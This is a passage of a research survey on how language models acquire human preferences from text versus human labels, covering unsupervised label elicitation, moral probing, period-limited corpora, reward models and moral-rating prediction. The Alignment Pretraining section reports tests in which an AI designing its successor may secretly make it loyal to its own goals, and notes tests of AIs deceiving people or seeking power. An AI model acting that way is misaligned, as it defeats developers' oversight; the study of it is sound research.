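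The temperature starts at 10. A change that lowers the score by five points has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the first step, but only about a 1 per cent chance at the 2,000th. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from bad initial labels. Finally, the researchers either train the base model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such searches work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that the model gives to all of them together, which is closely related to the score in ICM. The paper proves that, within a certain family of methods, favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. The search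 can only bring out what the model learned about people in training, so it will fail wherever that training gave a poor picture of what they want.

### Helpfulness, and an assistant trained without preference labels

The 68 per cent at the start of this section comes from Alpaca, a collection of user requests with two replies each. Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 2,000 comparisons and tested it on 933 others, counting an answer as correct if it matched the majority of four human judges. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.5 for crowdworkers' labels and 65.2 for labels from GPT-4o, a chat model. Contrast-consistent search reached only 53.0.

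Each crowdworker training label came from one person, whose judgment is noisier than a majority of four. A model trained on text by many writers may simply be closer to an average opinion than one crowdworker is, so it need not understand helpfulness better than people do to get this result. The result still means that text had already supplied about as much information as 2,000 quick human judgments could add.

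They also tried the method on a commercial scale, with the base model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. Since long prompts would not fit, they divided 5,000 pairs of replies into groups, trained the model on all but one group, used it to relabel that group, and repeated the process. They used the labels to train a reward model, then used that model to train a chat assistant. For comparison, they built a second assistant using high-quality human labels.

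A reward model from Claude 4 Opus gave both assistants equal scores on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding, and its chat scores rose about 2.5 times as fast during training. The reward model is commercial and was presumably trained partly on human feedback, so the scores measure agreement with one developer's standards.

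The reward model trained on self-generated labels did less well when the two reward models were tested directly. It was right 79 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers, which was better than a reward model trained on 512 human labels but worse than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66 per cent.

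Claude 4 models accept images, so their base model may have learned from more than text. The Llama result is better evidence about text alone, though web pages published after ChatGPT's release contain many replies by chat models that people had already trained to be helpful.

### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that their method, ICM, was bound to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. That poem always counted as the better one. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

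Their explanation is that the preference was not salient, meaning that the model would not readily settle on it. The word "sun" is easy to detect, but nothing in ordinary talk about good poetry suggests judging a poem by it. However, the test does not separate two possible reasons for failure. The preference was invented for the experiment, so no corpus recorded it and no method could have read it from the model. A preference could also be well recorded in text but less prominent than some other way of sorting the examples. The poem test shows the limit for private tastes, but a different kind of test is needed to find out whether the method can recover a preference that is recorded but inconspicuous.

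### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four text-only base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They first used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments of everyday moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." For every model, ICM's labels matched the human labels at least 81 per cent of the time, more often than labels from the model's chat version did.

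On the ETHICS dataset, the gains depended on the type of question.

| Model | Commonsense items, asked directly | Commonsense, ICM | Utilitarian items, asked directly | Utilitarian, ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% | 52% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% | 49% | 60% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But these items mostly ask which of two situations is more pleasant for one person, which requires no such weighing. The wording may be part of the problem. In the example they print, the question asks which statement is "more useful", while the claim to be judged uses "more pleasant". The two situations are a game of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle and one that tired him out enough to nap without whining. The first is arguably more pleasant and the second more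 useful. When the instruction is the model's main guide to what to look for, an inconsistent one could substantially lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82 per cent on these items, up from 76.

A further test covered 38 human rights and 213 groups of people, with claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". Base models gave the wrong answer 12.0 per cent of the time, chat models 9.9 per cent and ICM 4.1 per cent. ICM has an advantage on this test because the correct label for a given right is the same for every group. ICM searches for labels that predict one another, so it will tend to treat the groups alike regardless of what the model has learned about each one.

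The models' training data may also have included some of the answers. The longer commonsense items in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Crowdworkers wrote the shorter ones, but the dataset had been public for years before these models were trained. Norm Bank includes the ETHICS commonsense items, so the two benchmarks are not independent. Alizadeh and colleagues report no check for benchmark items in the training data, though OLMo 2's data is public and anyone could search it.

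A Reddit verdict that a model has memorized is still evidence that text contains preferences, because the verdict was in the text. It is much weaker evidence that the model could judge a dispute nobody has posted.

Wen and colleagues considered the same worry about their own benchmarks and thought it minor, partly because Llama scored close to chance when asked directly. That argument is weak because their prompts ended with a stray space. In Llama's training text, a space on its own usually comes before a number, so the model mostly predicted numbers instead of "True" or "False". The low score could therefore reflect the question's format more than ignorance of the answer. Their better evidence comes from the production comparisons used for the Claude assistant, which were not in that model's training text.

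### Simpler methods that do almost as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who found the stray space, tested which parts of ICM mattered in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026). They measured how much each part closed the gap between a base model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. If those accuracies were 50 and 70 per cent, a method that scored 66 per cent would close 80 per cent of the gap.

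Examples with random labels recovered between 53 and 93 per cent of it, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought Llama 3.1 70B to within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. A random label gives no information about which reply people preferred, so the example must have helped by showing the model the kind of question and the expected form of the answer.

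A simple method that combined two of ICM's components recovered 83 to 100 per cent. The model labels some examples, the labelled examples go into the next prompt, and the process repeats once or twice. When two labels contradict each other, the method keeps the one the model is more confident about. It does not calculate how well all the labels predict one another, which had seemed to be the central part of ICM.

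Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM's original results. With the published code and the same settings, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct answers, which the method's intended users don't have. Other researchers told them of similar problems. ICM also took hours to label those 256 examples, while the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

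These findings weaken the case for ICM as an algorithm but strengthen the case that base models already contain judgments of helpfulness, since such crude methods can bring them out.

The match with human labels did not last as the training sets grew. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, while the self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM at this size. They suggest that a small set of labels mainly brings out what a model has already learned, while a large set teaches it something new. If so, Alpaca's human judgments contain information about what people find helpful that the base model had not learned from text, or at least that none of these methods could extract.

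Coherence among labels may matter more when the instruction contains less information. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. Base models produced the labels, and chat models then used them as examples for answering new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy was 71.7 per cent, about the same as with the true majority answers (71.2). When they scrambled the labels, keeping the same proportion correct but making them inconsistent with one another, accuracy dropped by about eight points, to roughly what the chat model scored with no examples. The phrase "more helpful" already indicates a good deal about what a model should look for, but a country's name probably indicates less, so the examples have to supply more.

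### When something else stands out more

Shrivastava and colleagues note that their datasets were easy in one respect, because nothing in them was more salient than the right answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage and tested contrast-consistent search, the simple self-labelling method and several others, but not ICM, on Llama 3.1 base models.

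In one set of tests, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random.

| Feature added to one solution | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor is said to agree with its answer | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stays within 5 points |
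| Past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

The professor did the most harm, much as Alice had. These methods apparently find people's approval easily, even when the question is about something else.

Asking explicitly for the intended feature did not reliably help. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. For online comments, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness.

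The test closest to preferences mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, because people disagree about them. Canavan and colleagues' measure of relative confidence is 50 per cent when a method's scores are spread identically on both kinds of item and approaches 100 when the method is confident only about mathematics. No method that ran without correct labels for the task reached 60. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the self-labelling method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

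This follows from searching for labels that fit together. Answers from one political camp predict each other better than a mixture does, so the easiest way to get coherent labels is to adopt one camp's answers. In the online discussion of ICM titled *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one reader reported running a replication on everyday moral dilemmas. According to the model's own description, its labels separated restraint, self-care and keeping to principles from assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. That division is sensible, but the reader had not asked for it, and neither side is the right answer.

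### What people still supplied

The most important human contribution in all these experiments was the task sentence. Wen and colleagues told the Claude base model to judge whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Somebody at the company had already decided that these three qualities mattered, and that flattery or brevity did not deserve the same weight. The model judged which replies had those qualities. The task sentence therefore contains a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann found could not be inferred from behaviour.

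People also chose the examples in the standard benchmarks, which contain clear questions and roughly as many true claims as false ones. Real collections are often lopsided. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell harmless computer commands from malicious ones when given a collection in which 99 per cent were harmless. Given one harmless and one malicious sequence, none of the methods that used this collection without labels ranked the pair correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. Anyone extracting moral judgments from ordinary anecdotes could face a similar imbalance, because most of what people do in them is acceptable.

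People also supplied the consistency rule. This is harmless for comparisons, because two replies obviously can't each be better than the other. But on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions on which ICM scored 90.9 per cent, the rule indirectly revealed information about the correct answers. It required answers to the same question to share a label if they were in fact all true or all false. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are among the wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. A model that recognised one of these as wrong would automatically label the others correctly. Alpaca is therefore much better evidence of what a model can do without labels.

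Where training text is scarce, a few human answers can greatly improve accuracy. In the survey experiment, ICM did worst on Nigeria. Mahbub and colleagues then ran the search again with true survey answers fixed for the four questions where the model's labels were least certain. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than thirty points, to 70 per cent. With answers to four randomly chosen questions, it reached only 42 per cent.

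## Experiments that vary the training text or the number of human labels

Researchers who probe or prompt a finished model cannot change what it was trained on. Training experiments offer a better test, because researchers can train the same network twice, changing only part of the text, to see what that part contributes. They can also keep the model the same and vary the number of human judgments to see how much people still have to add.

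### Adding and removing documents

In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained models on text scored for how well it matched human preferences. A model trained this way learns both preferred and less preferred text, and its users can then ask for the preferred kind. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of around 100 million parameters trained this way produced less toxic text than models that were trained normally and corrected later.

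Maini and colleagues made several changes at once to the training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A GPT-4 model scored sample web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and smaller classifiers extended the scores to the rest. Language models then rewrote harmful pages to explain the harm, turned the worst ones into conversations in which someone politely refuses a request, and turned those conversations into moral lessons. A tag marked passages that might still be unsafe. The share of attacks that drew harmful output from the model fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

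One of the original pages was a caption for a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota in 1920, which mentioned that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it shows a very painful part of the country's history. The caption is evidence of what some people in 1920 were willing to buy. Most readers today would endorse the judgment in the conversation, but it came from a language model that had probably learned it partly from human feedback. The experiment therefore shows that a model can acquire values from text written to convey them, but it does not measure how much preference information ordinary writing contains. The same is true of *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), in which 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on text with comments about safety inserted throughout. They classified safe and unsafe content better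 than models that received safety training only afterwards.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison that only removed text. The team trained four text-only base models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text without most discussion of AI or of sinister non-human minds like HAL 9000, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

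The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 choices between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first results column, but not those in the second.

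| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary text leaned only weakly towards good conduct. Removing text about AI strengthened that leaning. With few descriptions of AI to draw on, the filtered model may have relied on what people generally expect of someone in a position of trust, though Tice and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

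Adding good examples had a much larger effect, but these examples were very unlike a sample of ordinary writing. Chat models, including GPT-5 Mini, wrote many of them, and each question in the covered group had an average of 2,815. Many described an AI that considered the bad action and explained why it chose the other action.

These scores measure what each model predicts an AI assistant would do. A model could represent that people object to deception and still predict that an AI will deceive them, because machines in stories often do. Documents about AI may therefore change how a model expects an AI to behave more than they change its information about what people want. One result fits this reading. After all four models received the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad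 action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. More examples of bad conduct may have made that conduct easier to train away.

After this further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the good examples, because the safety material in the further training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues did not repeat the runs, because each took about 20,000 chip-hours, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. After further training, the model chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time if the examples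 were added only in the last 1 per cent of base training, and 13.2 per cent if they were spread throughout.

### Text from before a cut-off year

Another way to vary the text is to train only on text written before a certain date. If people's values have changed since then, and text conveys values, the resulting model should judge some things differently from a model trained on modern text. Asking a modern model to play someone from the past is a poor substitute. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, reports that fine-tuned modern models could imitate period prose well enough to fool an automated judge, but people could still tell the imitations from real period prose.

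Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, was the largest model in this group when it appeared in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a chat model. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household, and collected 25 completions of each sentence from each model.

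The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie's answers described the death penalty for murder as justifiable and marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful. It could also interpret a question differently from a modern reader. For example, it interpreted a woman ending a pregnancy as giving birth until the researchers added "deliberately" to the sentence.

Ten out of twelve overstates how far apart the models are in general, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, including some on which survey answers had moved a long way. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial completions, so they forced it to choose one. The models differ in size and amount of human feedback as well as in the age of their text. Yakura and colleagues describe their version of talkie as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction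 tuning in another. The difference matters because Levine and colleagues released both a base version and a conversational one, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern chat model, to judge the conversational version's replies during training. After this training, an earlier conversational version replied in lists, like a web article.

Gallup surveys first fielded between 1936 and 1969 provide a rough check on eight of the questions. The public agreed with talkie's usual verdict on five of them, while tossing a coin would match four on average. The surveys also postdate talkie's corpus, so opinion may have shifted in between.

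Levine and colleagues built a twin of talkie with the same architecture but trained it on the modern web. They compared the two models on language, arithmetic and factual knowledge. Putting Yakura and colleagues' questions to the base versions of both would give a much cleaner comparison, because it would remove the differences in size and feedback, though some others would remain. Scanning errors make old text less useful for training. In controlled tests, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. Some later material also got past the date filter, since talkie has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

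A smaller experiment in Polish avoids the question of chat training. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of 107 million and 349 million parameters trained from scratch on text from before 1918. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", both wrote something like a hostile newspaper column. The smaller one produced the period's stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented alarming population figures. After a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. The hostile prompt named the topic, so one sample of each kind shows that the models had learned this prejudice and could reproduce it, but not how strongly it affected the rest of what they wrote.

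A model that imitated its corpus perfectly might still not share the preferences of the people who wrote it. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can answer as a writer from a given time and place, cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of what their writers thought. People in 1925 may have privately held views they would not have put in a newspaper. Still, if these results hold up in a better-controlled comparison, much of what a language model treats as acceptable depends on when its corpus ends.

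### When moral distinctions appear during training

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to watch a distinction emerge as a model trains on more text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a text-only base model, from the start of training to step 36,000. Each step used about two million tokens.

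By step 1,000, probes could distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" about 76 per cent of the time. But a classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained was right 86 per cent of the time, so the early probes showed little more than that the model had begun to separate words like "betrayed" from words like "greeted".

A harder set of sentences used milder words whose moral weight depended on the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Average probe accuracy on this set passed 70 per cent at around step 5,000. Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on three kinds of sentence and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of the words that signalled the moral difference, so probes that had only learned that "humiliate" is bad would have failed. Accuracy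 began near 55 per cent and levelled off at about 82 per cent around step 9,000. In the finished model it was 85 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the classifier given only words.

By step 9,000, the model had trained on about 19 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 2.2 trillion in its full training. A small model can therefore acquire simple moral distinctions from a tiny part of a modern corpus. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studied the same checkpoints and found that the directions for six kinds of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty, settled into a stable arrangement between steps 2,000 and 5,000. Probe accuracy kept rising after that, so later training seems to have strengthened these distinctions without rearranging them.

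*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for five moral concerns in base models, which have not yet been trained on human feedback, and concluded that later training changes these directions but does not create them. The directions were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, but a base model this recent may have learned from web pages written by chat models. The case for ordinary human writing as the source therefore rests more on the models trained on older text and on corpora that researchers can inspect.

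Reblitz-Richardson also varied the training text. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, he trained one copy of the model on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on the works of Charles Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74 or 75 per cent in all three. He then added random noise to the activations until the probes stopped working, to look for differences that accuracy might hide. The copy trained on moral statements tolerated the least noise, 1.37 on a scale adjusted for the size of the activations, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The adjusted difference between the copies trained on statements and on stories was only just larger than chance could explain. The copy trained on Darwin did about as well as the one trained on stories, so the experiment provides no evidence that the moral content of the extra text helped. It does suggest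 that repeating moral judgements in a fixed form adds little to what a model can learn from varied prose.

### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually make a reward model by training a language model further on preference labels. If all the values came from the labels, the choice of starting model would hardly matter. Christian and colleagues compared word probabilities in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama and found a difference before any preference training. They also tested ten leading reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma.

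Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for the best or greatest thing, in various wordings, and half for the worst. A dictionary compiled by psychologists sorted the words into agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed on the negative questions. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

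Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models gave high scores to words about relationships. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. So the two groups differed more in how they scored freedom and opportunity relative to love than in whether they scored love highly.

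A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma-based models did the same for care, loyalty and sanctity. On the negative questions, the order clearly reversed only for the care words. It stayed the same for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a tendency to favor certain words than a value.

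Differences in size among the ten reward models do not explain the pattern, although three of the four based on Gemma had 27 billion parameters and none based on Llama had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of chat models from both families in all 21 pairings, with Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion. In every pairing, the Llama model gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and the Gemma model to "Love", and the gap mostly grew with size.

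The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because neither company publishes its training text and the two model families differ in more than their text. The result shows that values present before preference training persist after it, but not which documents those values came from.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical settings and data, to see how many labels it would take to remove the difference. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as training raised the scores of words like "choice" in the Gemma-based model and words like "families" in the Llama-based one. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

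They repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap. Qwen-based reward models leaned towards communion more than Gemma-based ones did, and even after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models. A large gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method deliberately preserved part of the original language model, which may have preserved its values too.

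Most comparisons probably have little bearing on this question. Labeling one recipe as clearer than another does not indicate whether freedom is greater than love, so the model keeps its initial leaning. A smaller gap also does not mean that either model moved closer to human opinion, because the experiment included no human answers to the 54 questions.

### How much one comparison can add

A preference label picks one of two replies, so it cannot carry more than one bit. It carries less if raters make mistakes. Suppose that a developer wants the reward model to learn a certain verdict for each pair, and that a rater gives this verdict 75 per cent of the time on every pair. Each label then carries at most

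1 − H₂(0.75) = 1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits,

where H₂ is the same measure of uncertainty as in Fano's inequality. At this rate, 77,000 comparisons carry at most about 14,500 bits. Stored as plain text, that is about 1,800 characters, or less than a page.

The figure is calculated as if the mistakes were spread evenly. If raters were always right on half of the pairs and guessed on the other half, they would still be right 75 per cent of the time. Each label would then carry half a bit on average, for a total of 38,500 bits, if the learner could tell the two halves apart. The total cannot exceed 77,000 bits, whatever the pattern of mistakes.

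The labels can add at most 14,500 bits, but the rest of what a good reward model captures about people's preferences need not all come from the text it was pretrained on. Some of it may be easy to learn. A network with no pretraining could discover from a few dozen labels that raters like longer replies. The replies themselves also carry information, since the 77,000 pairs contain millions of words, many of them perhaps written by chat models. The limit is also the same for every starting model, though a network with no pretraining would presumably make far worse use of the labels.

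Comparing how many labels different starting models need to reach the same accuracy gives better evidence of what text supplied. If a base model needs 1,000 labels where an untrained network needs 100,000, training on text has replaced most of the labelling for that task. If human labels teach a model something that its own labels cannot, they supply information that it did not get from text. In the experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues, about 30,000 human labels did this for Llama 3.1 70B. If those labels were as noisy as the ones in the example above, they carried at most about 5,700 bits.

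### Votes, examples and written principles

Labels that people have already produced for other reasons can reduce the number a developer needs to buy. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which paired Reddit comments by their upvotes, added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on the final human comparisons. Training on votes and edits in this stage helped models learn more from a small number of final labels.

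*WorldPM* applied the approach on a much larger scale, using 15 million pairs from StackExchange. More pairs and larger models steadily improved the detection of deliberately misleading replies. Performance on questions with definite answers improved mainly in the largest models, and performance on tests of subjective taste did not improve consistently. The votes could carry up to 15 million bits about what StackExchange users prefer, but much of this may not help predict anyone else's taste. Using a smaller set of these votes to predict chatbot users' choices gave 62.8 per cent accuracy, which by the same formula is only about 0.05 bits per choice.

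Reward models can also be pretrained without human labels, by learning to recognise whether two replies came from the same language model. People then only have to indicate which model's replies to imitate. That choice supplies the human preference, though earlier human feedback may already have shaped the chosen model's replies.

Developers can also train a model on examples of good replies instead of comparisons. *LIMA* (2023) argued that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples are enough to turn a strong base model into a useful assistant. An example contains far more information than a comparison, which provides at most one bit, so 1,000 examples are not necessarily less human input than 77,000 comparisons. A good language model needs very roughly one bit per character to encode English, so a 300-word reply could hold around 1,700 bits and a thousand replies 1.7 million. Most of this information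 is about the subject of the reply, such as how to prune a rose, rather than what makes a reply good. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much information about preferences people supplied.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used the same recipe to teach a text-only model to follow instructions without picking up modern habits. The model had 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from between 1700 and 1913. Apart from a short list of grammatical words, each of the 1,000 replies could use only words from the old passage it was based on. This kept modern vocabulary out of the replies, but Claude Opus wrote the matching instructions and a language model ranked the candidate replies for quality, so the model was partly learning a 2020s chat model's standard for a good answer.

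Written principles are the most compact form of preference information. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to judge which of two replies was less harmful. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A principle 100 characters long holds about 100 bits, as much as 530 comparisons at 0.19 bits each. It also applies to every pair of replies the model judges.

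A principle can be this short only because the model has already learned to use words like "harmful" and "respectful". Teaching an untrained network the same distinction through labels alone would require a great many labels. The drawback is that the model's earlier training also determines whatever the principle leaves open. For example, if the principle is to prefer the reply that shows more concern for a person's wellbeing, a model that leans towards freedom might favour letting an eighty-year-old man continue to live alone, while one that leans towards love might favour moving him in with his daughter.

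## How well models predict human judgments and choices

The most direct way to find out what a model has learned about people's preferences is to have it predict what they will say or do, then check the predictions against what happened. The results range from almost perfect to barely better than guessing, largely because researchers have asked models to predict different things.

### Four things to predict

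Suppose people rate three actions from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right). Their average ratings are −2 for keeping a lost wallet, 0 for taking the last biscuit and 2 for giving up a seat on the bus. One model predicts −4, 0 and 4. A model could get four things right about such ratings, each usually harder than the one before.

- The order of average judgments. The model's order is perfect. Its correlation with the human averages is also perfect (*r* = 1), because correlation doesn't change when one set of numbers is a stretched copy of the other.
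- Their size. The model is wrong by two points at each end.
- The spread of opinion. An average of 0 for the biscuit could mean that nobody minds, or that half of people say −4 and the other half say 4.
- One person's answer. A model that knew opinion was split down the middle would still have to work out which half a particular guest belonged to.

An assistant choosing the less objectionable of two plans only needs to rank them correctly. To decide whether a plan is bad enough to justify waking the assistant's owner at night, it needs to estimate how bad the plan is. To buy that owner a birthday present, it needs to predict that particular person's preferences.

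People's answers also vary from one occasion to the next, which limits how well anything can predict them, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. They often estimate it by asking people the same questions twice, and report a model's accuracy as a share of the rate at which people repeat their answers. This slightly overstates how close the model comes to the limit. For example, someone who gives their usual answer to yes-or-no questions nine times out of ten will repeat an answer 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time.

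### Moral ratings

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model already trained on human feedback, on 464 short scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. After being given 16 other scenarios with ratings, the model rated the 464, and its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. It differed from people in a few cases involving competing loyalties. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not.

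Even with a correlation this high, a model's ratings can be too high or too low. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study comparing ratings from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

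*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reused 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios and published the ratings for each one. Ratings from the chat model GPT-4o-mini correlated with people's ratings at 0.99. Yet they were off by about 0.9 points on average and were too extreme in 29 of the 30 cases, much as in the example of the wallet and the bus seat. Shrinking every rating by a quarter would more than halve the error, but nobody could know to make that correction without some human ratings.

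People rated all 30 actions as clearly good or clearly bad, with no averages between −1.9 and 2.4. A rule that gave every good action one fixed score and every bad action another would also correlate with these averages at 0.99. The model's correlation therefore shows that it can tell good actions from bad ones, but hardly tests whether it can predict which of two bad actions people think is worse. The earlier result on the 464 scenarios is better evidence of that ability, because those scenarios varied more in severity.

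Dillion and colleagues checked that their model had not memorised the scenarios. Schröder and colleagues suspected the wording was still too familiar, so they changed a word or two in each scenario and had people and models rate the new versions.

| Original | Changed version | People's average | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
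| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour gets in | … an elderly mosquito gets in | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

On the changed versions, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people fell to 0.53. The correlation was 0.46 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.64 for the base model Llama 3.1 70B.

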